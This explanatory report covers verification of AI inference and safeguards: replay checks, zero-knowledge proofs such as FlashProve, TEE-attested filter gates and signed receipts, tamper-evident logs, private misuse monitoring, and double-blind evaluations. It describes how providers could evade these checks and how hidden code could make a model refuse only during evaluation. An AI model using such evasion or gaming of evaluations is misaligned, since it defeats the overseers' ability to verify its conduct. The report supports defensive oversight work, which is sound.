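4. The machine runs the request and the recorded answer through the model and tests whether the model would have produced each token (a word or part of a word) after the text before it.

Replaying an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the machine already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once. If the auditor samples one request in a thousand, replaying them adds less than a thousandth of the original computing time. The auditor also needs storage for the records and a machine large enough to hold the model.

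Both sides must trust that machine. The developer needs to know that it will not leak the weights or customers' conversations, and the auditor needs to know that it runs the approved weights and reports results accurately. An ordinary customer could not run the check because, as Song notes, they lack the weights, the hidden context and the seed. *TensorCommitments* (2026) likewise criticises TOPLOC, a leading replay method, because its verifier needs the weights and a lot of GPU memory. For a closed model, the machine would therefore probably stand on the developer's premises under some form of joint control. One machine is at least far easier to guard than a data centre.

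Checking answers also gives the developer some security. An intruder who controlled a server could smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses replay to look for this, since the altered wording would not match what the model should have produced.

### Why identical requests give different answers

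A model may give different outputs for the same request and seed, even on a machine running the claimed model, which complicates replay.

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way and ends at 1,000. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips and programs split them differently, so their totals can differ.

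Other people's requests can also affect the result, because servers process requests in batches and the size of a batch can change how the GPU splits up its sums. A customer who sends the same question at noon and at midnight may therefore get slightly different numbers. Fixing the seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the random choice of words.

Many large models amplify these differences because they are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is used, and the results then differ by much more than the rounding error. A rounding error can also change which token the model outputs when the top two are nearly tied. All the later text can then differ, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. The replay machine therefore follows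 the recorded answer token by token instead of writing its own.

### Setting a tolerance

The verifier has to accept small rounding differences but still detect when the provider has substituted a cheaper model. One approach compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. In *TOPLOC*, the provider condenses some of them into a short fingerprint that changes little under rounding differences. The verifier runs the same text through the claimed model and compares fingerprints. In the experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the two sides used different types of GPU.

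Someone can still cheat this check by writing an answer with a cheaper model, running the finished text through the real model and submitting the fingerprints from that run. Such fingerprints show that the real model has processed the text but not that it wrote it, so *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* calls them proofs of "reconstructability".

*DiFR* (2025) compares the output tokens themselves. The seed almost fully determines what the claimed model would write, so the verifier can recompute each choice and measure how far the recorded token departs from the expected one. Occasional differences between nearly tied tokens are normal, but a string of unlikely tokens is suspicious. Within 300 tokens, the method separated ordinary output from that of a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that, given one sample of each, it would rank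 the compressed one as more suspicious over 999 times in 1,000. The provider does no extra work, and anyone can use the method today on open models. For closed models, it again needs a trusted machine with the weights, and someone has to fix the seed in advance so that the provider cannot search for one that makes its text pass.

Both methods rest on measurements of honest machines. It is also possible to derive a tolerance from the arithmetic. If a machine adds $k$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and each addition has a relative rounding error of at most $u$, the error in the total is at most about

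$$(k-1)\,u\sum_{i=1}^{k}|x_i|$$

whatever the order. Two honest machines can differ by no more than twice that. The trouble is that errors build up from layer to layer, and a bound on the whole model would be loose enough to let a cheat through. Song gets around this by recording the inputs and outputs of each operation and checking each one separately, starting from its own recorded inputs. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million blocks of mostly matrix arithmetic and 1.96 million rows of other operations fell outside its bound. The test covered honest computation only, so it supports a low rate of false alarms and leaves open how much a cheat could save while staying within the bounds. Song measured that as well, and found that on long texts a provider could skip a third to a half of the computing if the checker saw only the outputs of the model's attention layers.

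### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the committed records is false, and the auditor checks $n$ of them at random. Each pick is genuine with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ are genuine with probability about $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore about

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one record in 10,000 is false ($p = 0.0001$) and the auditor checks 30,000, the chance of finding at least one false record is $1-0.9999^{30000}$, or about 95%. The number of records the auditor must check hardly depends on the size of the service, so a company that answered 100 million requests a day would have to open only 0.03% of that day's records to give the same assurance.

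Catching rarer cheating takes proportionally more checks. Forethought worries that a company could alter its model's answers for a single group or even one person. If only one record in a million is false, 30,000 checks have about a 3% chance of catching one, and a 95% chance would take about three million. A customer who suspects this would do better to ask for a check of their own requests.

The formula also assumes that the test never makes a mistake. If it wrongly flags one honest record in 10,000, then 30,000 checks produce about three false alarms, as many as the genuine hits in the example. An auditor would have to examine every flagged record more closely, and a developer that did cheat could claim that the flag was a false alarm. This is a good reason to measure error rates at a fixed threshold on the model and machines in question, rather than relying only on an AUC.

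Above all, the calculation holds only for records that the developer committed. If the developer never logs an answer, sampling cannot find it, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the record is complete, which has to come from monitoring the data centre. The developer must also commit the records before learning which ones the auditor will choose.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything else, and it needs neither a trusted chip nor a second machine with the weights. These proofs have become much faster since MIRI objected to their slowness.

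These proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. To check a claim that $AB = C$, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes far fewer steps than multiplying $A$ by $B$. If $C$ is wrong anywhere, the test fails for nearly every choice of $r$. Proof systems for AI models use more elaborate tests in the same spirit. They turn the whole computation into equations and check those at random points. The prover derives the random points by hashing its own commitments, so that nobody has to send it questions, and masks the values it reveals so that the weights stay hidden.

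The fastest published system for a very large model is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a defence against routing services that swap in a cheaper model and attackers who alter the text on its way to the user. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, runs the model as usual and later produces a proof for each request. The verifier needs the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof.

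Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second.
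- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes. An ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds.
- Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast, though part of that may come from differences in hardware. The difference in speed is smaller when FlashProve is compared with other systems. *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system, reports 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token for FlashProve and 30.2 for zkLLM, a 2024 system that ran on an older GPU. The Sable system is about as fast as FlashProve on some models, but its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so a developer with secret weights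 could not safely publish the proofs.

A slowdown of 72 to 94 times makes it impractical to prove every request, but a developer could prove a sample. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 would take a little over three days to prove 30,000 requests of 1,024 tokens. An auditor could then get the 95% assurance in the earlier example without a trusted machine to redo the computation. But the auditor would see the sampled requests and answers, so either customers would have to accept that or the verifier would have to run in protected hardware.

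FlashProve cannot yet check which model produced an answer in a commercial service. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while people often give closed models whole documents or code bases. The software may also contain mistakes. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. The prover has not been formally checked in this way. An error in the prover should not make a correct verifier accept a false answer, but it could leak information about the weights, which is the developer's main worry.

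Song points out that FlashProve and similar systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas the service runs in floating point. The two versions can disagree on long texts or near-ties between candidate tokens, leaving an honest provider without a valid proof. Because whether a proof exists depends on hidden values inside the model, an attacker could also learn about those values by seeing which of many requests lack one.

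Song's system, FlashProve-Next, proves random samples of the floating-point computation, using the tolerance described above. It also commits the provider to its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing words, which would cover changes like the altered prompts in the Fable case. At the default settings, though, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or substitute almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proving work by a factor of about 6.6. So many samples are needed because a dishonest provider can generate proofs in private and discard the bad ones until one passes. A faster version took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has yet to prove that this version hides everything it should. The objection to FlashProve seems right, but the replacement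 is not ready for a large model either.

### Anthropic's prototype

In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks its production outputs against a specific set of weights. The prototype is one of the "moonshot" research projects on Anthropic's safety roadmap. It has caught one benign fault, which suggests that the signing of internal token traffic works on real requests. That fault is little evidence of how well the prototype would catch deliberate substitution. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish tests with known cheats and the resulting error rates.

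Anthropic renamed its "provable inference" project "inference verification" because it decided the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The project's goal is high confidence that nobody has altered the stream of tokens. The change makes sense for a company that is guarding against intruders and already trusts its own engineers. A customer or regulator who doubts the company itself would lose some assurance if the result fell short of a proof.

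Only Anthropic can use the check today. Outsiders do not receive the signatures and would learn little from them without knowing which machines hold the signing keys and what software those machines run. FlashProve is public, but there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other laboratory, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

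To rely on the prototype, an outsider would first need a public commitment to the tested weights. The signing keys would also have to be held in attested hardware running code that an independent auditor had read. If the keys could not be secured this way, the auditor could instead choose records to recompute on a machine that both sides trust. For its confidential computing work, Anthropic is exploring designs that include part of this arrangement, with other parties validating the trusted code and managing independent keyservers, its name for key brokers. If a regulator or auditor ran a keyserver for the weights, it could withhold the key from any server whose software did not sign its answers as agreed.

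## Showing that the developer's safeguards ran on every request

A developer could serve the same weights that evaluators tested but leave its classifiers off for some customers, or turn them off at busy times to save money. The answers would still pass every check on the model. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft internet standard for recording refusals, gives the AI system Grok as an example. It says that in January 2026 Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider maintained that its moderation was working, and that nobody outside the company could check.

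One remedy is to put a program called a gate between users and the model. The gate filters and logs every request and answer, and it runs inside a TEE so that the hardware can attest to it.

### One request through the gate

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a working gate for AI agents. A public wrapper program containing the filter starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The wrapper then loads the developer's secret agent and handles all of its inputs and outputs. For each answer, the wrapper obtains a new attestation that includes a hash of the request and the answer. In tests, verification caught every attempt to alter the filter's code, the attestation or the answer. Running in the TEE made filtering and answering 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation added another tenth of a second.

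In these tests, both the language model, GPT-5.1, and the content classifier, Llama Guard 3, ran outside the TEE. The attestation therefore showed that the wrapper had requested a classification from an outside service, but not what that service ran. The developer of a closed model could fix this by running the model and the classifiers in protected hardware too.

Suppose a chemist at a paint company asks such a model which solvents react dangerously with nitric acid.

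1. The chemist's software checks the TEE's attestation and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
2. The gate gives the request the next number, 4,212, and logs its arrival before any classifier sees it.
3. A classifier scores the request for danger. The score is below the limit, so the gate passes the request to the model along with the developer's hidden instructions.
4. The model's answer returns to the gate, where another classifier scores it.
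5. The gate logs the outcome, signs a receipt and sends it to the chemist with the answer. If either classifier had blocked the exchange, the chemist would have received a refusal and a receipt for that.

Requests must be able to reach the model only through the gate. Gloria Z, who wrote *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* as a fellow at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), warns that a program's presence on a machine does not guarantee that it will run. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a TEE can communicate with the outside only through one predefined channel, and the approved software could connect that channel only to the gate. If the key broker also releases the weights only to software that includes the gate, a server without the gate has only encrypted weights.

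The gate also needs protection from the secret code behind it. Jin and colleagues warn that a developer's agent might run commands inside the TEE and bypass the filter. They suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts, which cannot execute anything. That would not suit a closed model, because its serving code has to execute. Its gate should therefore run in a separate virtual machine from that code.

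### What the receipt contains

Some systems already issue receipts for AI answers. In *EigenAI* (2026), the operator signs a receipt containing a model identifier and hashes of the request and output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signature that is made inside a TEE and also covers the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A receipt showing that safeguards ran would need several more fields.

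| Field | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the request and answer | The receipt belongs to this exchange | Whether the exchange was harmful |
| Measurement of the model | Which weights and serving code the machine loaded | Whether evaluators tested the same ones |
| Measurement of the filter | Which gate program and classifiers the machine loaded | How many harmful requests they miss |
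| Policy version | The score limits, forbidden subjects and exempt accounts in force | Whether those rules are sensible |
| Verdict | Whether the gate allowed, blocked or exempted the request | Whether the decision was correct |
| Counter | The request's place in this server's sequence | Requests that went to other servers |

The policy version needs its own field because a developer can disable a filter without changing the program. If the gate blocks anything that scores above 0.5 and someone raises the limit to 0.99, almost everything gets through, but the filter's measurement stays the same. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. The policy field should therefore hold a hash of the complete settings file, including the list of exempt accounts.

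Recording exemptions as a separate verdict would also let an auditor count them. Anthropic could use these receipts to prove how much of its traffic skips its classifiers, without naming the exempt customers.

The request's hash hides the text only if nobody can guess it, although *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* asserts that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the original text. An employer who suspected the chemist of asking a particular question could hash that question and look for a match. Kamimura lists this attack and recommends restricting access to the log. A more reliable defence is for the chemist's software to add a long random number to the text before hashing. The employer would then have to guess the number too, and the chemist could reveal it later to prove what the receipt refers to.

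### Finding missing records

Suppose the developer wants to hide request 4,212 because the model gave a dangerous answer. If the developer deletes the record, the log skips from 4,211 to 4,213. It can't renumber the later records to close the gap, because each is signed with a key that exists only inside the TEE.

The gate can also chain the records together. If $e_i$ is the content of record $i$, the gate calculates

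$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

and stores $h_i$ with the record, so every hash depends on all the records before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a program that recalculates such a chain and reports the first record that does not fit. On an ordinary computer the chain gives little protection against the log's owner, who can delete a record and recalculate everything after it. The TEE prevents this by refusing to sign the new version.

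Kamimura's draft adds a useful precaution. The system must record a request before the safety check begins and later add exactly one outcome. In a complete log, therefore,

$$N_{\text{received}} = N_{\text{refused}} + N_{\text{answered}} + N_{\text{failed}}$$

If the operator cuts the power to stop the gate from recording an embarrassing outcome, the log will contain a request with no outcome. Kamimura points out that deleting a request together with its outcome keeps the equation in balance. The counter would expose that deletion. The draft is at an early stage, and as of October 2026 Kamimura knew of no implementation outside the organisation that wrote it.

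A counter reveals deletions from the middle of a log but not from its end. If the developer deletes request 4,212 and everything after it, the remaining numbers have no gap. The gate should therefore send its latest number and hash to an outside party at short intervals, perhaps every minute, so that the developer could hide at most a minute of traffic this way.

Restarts are harder to deal with. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that some TEEs have no storage that survives a restart, so an operator might restart the gate from an old saved state and reuse numbers for different requests. The outside party can prevent this by refusing any number it has already seen. Customers can help by keeping their receipts, since two valid receipts with the same number from the same server would prove something had gone wrong.

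Customers also need a way to check that the log still includes their requests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests storing the records in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. Anyone who has that final hash can confirm that a log of 100 million records includes a given one by checking about 27 hashes. But a dishonest developer might show one log to customers and another to a regulator. Kamimura recommends that verifiers compare the final hashes they receive, or that the developer register its records with several independent logs.

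None of these measures can reveal a request that never reached the gate. Gloria Z describes how a machine's owner could start a second virtual machine that bypasses all monitoring while the first continues to produce perfect attestations. The key broker prevents this only if it controls every copy of the weights, and a developer that trained the model could have kept another copy. Receipts therefore support claims only about particular servers, so a claim about the whole company again depends on monitoring the data centre.

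### Coverage, version and effectiveness

IFP, an American think tank, compares hardware verification to the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove how far a car had travelled. An odometer does not show whether the brakes work, and receipts are limited in the same way. They can show that a filter ran and that it was the version evaluators tested, but only testing can show that it stops harmful requests.

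Evaluators publish the hashes of the classifiers and settings they tested, so anyone can compare these with later receipts and link a filter to its test results. But developers need to update filters quickly when they discover a new attack. If every update had to wait for a new evaluation, the known weakness would stay open until then. A regulator could instead allow the update immediately and require a test within, say, two weeks. The log would show how many requests the untested version handled.

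Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks. If the filter runs on all traffic, it stops 950 and misses 50. If the developer applies it to only 80% of requests without disclosing it, and the harmful ones are spread evenly, 760 are stopped and 240 get through. Attestation could expose the gap in coverage and so help prevent 190 of those misses. The other 50 would still get through with full coverage, each with a valid receipt showing the verdict "allowed".

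A filter that blocks 95% of attempts is also less effective against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts and a 90% chance in 45. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals, which raises their chances, but the developer can close an account after the first few attempts. The filter therefore depends on investigators who can see a series of attempts.

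The catch rate comes from a test on a particular set of harmful requests, and it can be low. When Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on a public dataset, it caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. A developer using this filter could provide a genuine attestation with every answer and still miss many unsafe messages, so Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. Their system also requires the filter to be public, so a dishonest developer can test harmful answers against it until one passes. Developers of closed models can keep their filters secret from attackers, but then outsiders need an auditor to read the code for them.

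*Refusal Transparency* (2026), another draft internet standard, proposes running a published set of attacks against a system and signing each result, so that anyone can check that nobody has edited it. But a developer can train its filter to recognise published attacks, so evaluators also need attacks that the developer has never seen.

### Monitoring conversations that the developer cannot read

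An encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE hides the conversation from the developer's investigators too. In the summer of 2026 this conflict between privacy and monitoring became a commercial problem for Anthropic.

On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days so that it could detect misuse spread over several sessions and accounts (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the models on those terms. Microsoft restricted its internal use, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

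On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for misuse across related conversations. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the full alert and can share the conversation to appeal.

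Anthropic changed its approach the next month. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that also lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. It sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

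Sending flags to the customer makes sense if the culprit is a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen password. If the customer itself is the attacker, someone else also needs to know. OpenAI's arrangement handles this case better because OpenAI receives a signal and can act on it, though it has to decide whether to suspend a customer based on a label. Neither company's announcement makes clear whether its system can connect activity across customers, which it would need to do to catch an attacker who had opened accounts under different company names.

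These systems rely on encryption and access rules, and neither announcement mentions attestation. The monitoring software has to decrypt conversations to analyse them, and customers mostly have to take the developer's word that its staff cannot look at them at that point. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, gave a talk called *Improving Safety with Privacy* for the computing association USENIX. Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation could give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a written policy, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

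In an attested version, the customer's key service would release the keys only to a TEE running the approved monitor. Filters inside the TEE could block dangerous requests immediately without revealing their contents to anyone. The monitor could also publish daily totals, such as the number of requests blocked in each category. A regulator could then see, for example, that attempts to design pathogens had tripled, but not who was responsible. If a customer has only a few users, even a total can identify someone, so the monitor would have to leave out small totals or add random noise to them.

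To catch the people responsible, the monitor has to disclose something about them. The approved software could release a conversation to a named reviewer only after it has been flagged, and log every release. An auditor could then count the releases without reading the conversations, and compare the total with what the developer had promised.

### Whether enforcement requires surveillance

Gloria Z's essay gives the most complete argument that such a system can enforce rules without mass surveillance. She wrote it during a fellowship in MIRI's technical governance programme, and it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. She considers the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes, but she does not think preventing misuse requires someone to read people's chats.

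Her alternative is to regulate how the software handles data. Every request must pass through access controls, filters and audit logging, and the hardware attests that the software enforcing this is running. If a filter flags a conversation, it goes to a second private AI system, which decides what to do under its own rules, including privacy rules. Users can prove that they are old enough or have permission without linking their identity to what they type. A customer's software already checks the attestation before sending any data, and an auditor would use nearly the same process. She adds that the same method could verify that a government is not using AI to spy on people.

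A developer can apply rules to every conversation without its staff reading them all. How well this protects people depends on how often the filter is wrong. In the service with 10 million daily requests, 9,999,000 are harmless. If the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 of these, it produces about 10,000 false alarms a day alongside 950 correct flags. Disclosing every flagged conversation to a human reviewer would then expose thousands of innocent people daily, and about 91% of the disclosures would be mistakes.

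This is a good reason for a second private system. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, reviewers would receive about 100 innocent conversations and 855 harmful ones a day. That calculation is optimistic, because two classifiers are likely to make mistakes on the same requests. Even so, about 100 people a day would be wrongly suspected. To appeal, they would probably have to show someone their conversation and so lose their privacy. OpenAI's business customers can at least use their own records to appeal, but a member of the public may not have kept any.

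Secret rules are a more serious problem. Because outsiders see only a hash of the rules, a government could order a developer to flag discussions of a protest movement, and the receipts would still be valid. A developer may also add rules to protect its business, as with the Claude Fable classifier that looked for people developing rival language models. Publishing the rules in full would help attackers avoid them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the list of forbidden subjects and the number of flags for each, keep the technical details secret, and have an auditor confirm that the software flags nothing else.

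The list may also grow. From the start, Anthropic's retention policy covered future models the company chose to designate, and its terms for its models in this group also apply on other companies' cloud platforms. OpenAI's promise of zero retention has a legal exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, which it keeps for staff to review. Few people would object to that exception, but it shows that the law can require disclosure from a system designed to avoid it, and later laws could add exceptions with less public support.

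Attestation makes it harder to widen the rules in secret, because any change produces a new policy hash in a public log, but a developer or government could still widen them openly. The key broker could provide a stronger check by releasing the weights only under policies signed by several independent parties, including one that represents users. Gloria Z's claim seems right for a short public list of forbidden subjects and a few recorded disclosures. With a long secret list and automatic reports to the police, the same hardware would be an efficient surveillance tool, even if no employee ever read a chat.

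### A leased model with a meter and an off-switch

All of this assumes that the developer runs the service. A 2023 demonstration showed how a developer might keep some control over a model on a customer's premises without seeing any conversations. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes an AI custodian that leases a model to a borrower it does not trust. The custodian wants to hide the weights, receive reliable reports of how much the borrower uses the model, and be able to shut the model down.

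The borrower starts a TEE that contains no model on an Intel processor. The TEE sends its attestation to the custodian's server, which checks it and sends the model over an encrypted connection. Before answering each query, the TEE checks with the custodian's server that the user has allowance left. Once the allowance runs out, the model stops answering until the custodian grants more. To turn the model off, the custodian shuts down its server, and the TEE then stops answering all queries.

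The team demonstrated the allowance and the off-switch with COVIDNet, a small model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) cautions that the system was not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips and still needed countermeasures against some hardware attacks. Mithril no longer maintains BlindAI, the software used in the demonstration, and has moved to a successor that supports GPUs.

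The meter counted queries without examining them, so a borrower could have used the whole allowance on harmful requests without the custodian noticing. A developer leasing out a language model would need to put a filter in the TEE as well, and could have it report the number of blocked requests along with the total.

The off-switch works only because the TEE needs permission for every query, so the model also stops if the custodian's server fails or the connection drops. A hospital or a defence ministry might not accept that. If each permission lasted a day, the model would keep running through short interruptions, but a borrower who cut the connection could keep using it for up to a day after the custodian tried to stop it. The Future of Life Institute imagines the United States leasing advanced models to its allies in this way. This would protect the weights from the ally and keep the ally's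 data confidential, and it would also let the United States switch off the ally's AI.

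## Testing a secret model inside protected hardware

Proof that a server runs the model or filter that evaluators tested is only as useful as the test. Testing a closed model normally requires one side to trust the other with a secret. The developer can read any questions sent through its API, and an evaluator who is given the weights can copy them. A double-blind evaluation runs the test inside a TEE, so the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions or answers.

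### What each side could lose

A test becomes less informative once its questions enter a model's training data, since the model may score well only because it has seen them before. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam paper in advance. A developer can leak the questions into training by accident if it logs them and later trains on the logs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to log an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator cannot check whether they keep that promise. Some questions are also sensitive in themselves, and the *AViD Workshop 2026* summary mentions private tests that might contain classified data.

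Developers rarely share their models' weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to keep a test secret. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often have limited access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide how much access to give, and often allow only black-box testing.

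### A double-blind evaluation from start to finish

The method builds on an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short public program and start it in a TEE. After checking the attestation, each would send in a balance, and the program would output which one is richer and delete everything. This works because both can read the whole program. In an AI evaluation, however, the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading it may both contain trade secrets.

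*Double Blind Evals* describes a procedure that allows for secret code. The procedure uses PySyft, a program made by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

1. One side rents a machine with a TEE and starts PySyft on it. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides request an attestation and compare the measurements with the values they expect.
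3. If necessary, each side uploads a mock version of its secret, such as invented questions in the real format, so that the other can write code that will work with it.
4. Each side uploads its real model or questions, along with its code. It may black out the parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
5. Each side reads the visible code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The TEE runs the test and sends the result to whichever side, or sides, they chose in advance.

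A companion tool, syft-restrict, checks that the blacked-out code uses only operations from an agreed list, such as multiplying matrices with PyTorch, an open-source AI library. No operation on the list can open a network connection, so the code cannot send the questions to the developer.

The list does not show that the developer's code runs the model faithfully. Using only permitted arithmetic, hidden code could detect a dangerous question and push the model towards a refusal that customers would not get. Someone the evaluator trusts would have to read the code to rule that out.

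### Trials with public models

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran in 2024 on an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old open model from OpenAI, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The system did not hide the model's architecture from the researcher running the test, though a developer would probably want that hidden for a real model.

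The trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and approve it together. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The test had five questions, too few to predict how long a real test would run. Approval would take longer with real secrets, because each side would have to read the other's code closely for leaks and involve its lawyers. After the 2026 pilots, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck.

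*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to people who use a model after the test. A TEE signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a log. When the developer later serves the model, another TEE checks that the weights match the logged hash and stops if they don't. Each answer then carries an attestation linking it to the audited model and its score.

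The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Because the prototype ran on CPUs and had little memory, they compressed the weights to 4-bit numbers. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, and compared it with an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU.

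| | Compressed model in a TEE | Full-precision model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

By these figures, the audit cost about 48 times as much as running the model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a headline figure of 21.7 times, which matches the cost of an ordinary CPU without a TEE. The TEE about doubled the cost of using a CPU, so most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. They expected a version on GPUs with TEEs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

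The compressed model was also noticeably worse at general knowledge. The protocol can prove that a TEE made the compressed copy from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an audit of the copy could therefore count as a valid approximation. Relying on such an audit seems risky when testing for dangerous abilities, because the full model might succeed at a task that the copy fails.

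Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the TEE, which in this case was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating an audit on TEEs from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this makes the weights and the questions less safe, because a thief who breaks any one of the TEEs can steal both.

### The Gemini pilots

The first evaluations with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google announced them on 27 August and referred readers to a technical report written with its partners, *Double Blind Evals*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content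 that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the pilots as a world first, but calling the model "frontier-class" is generous. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* dates from July 2025, and by the time of the announcement the company had released newer models in the series, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*.

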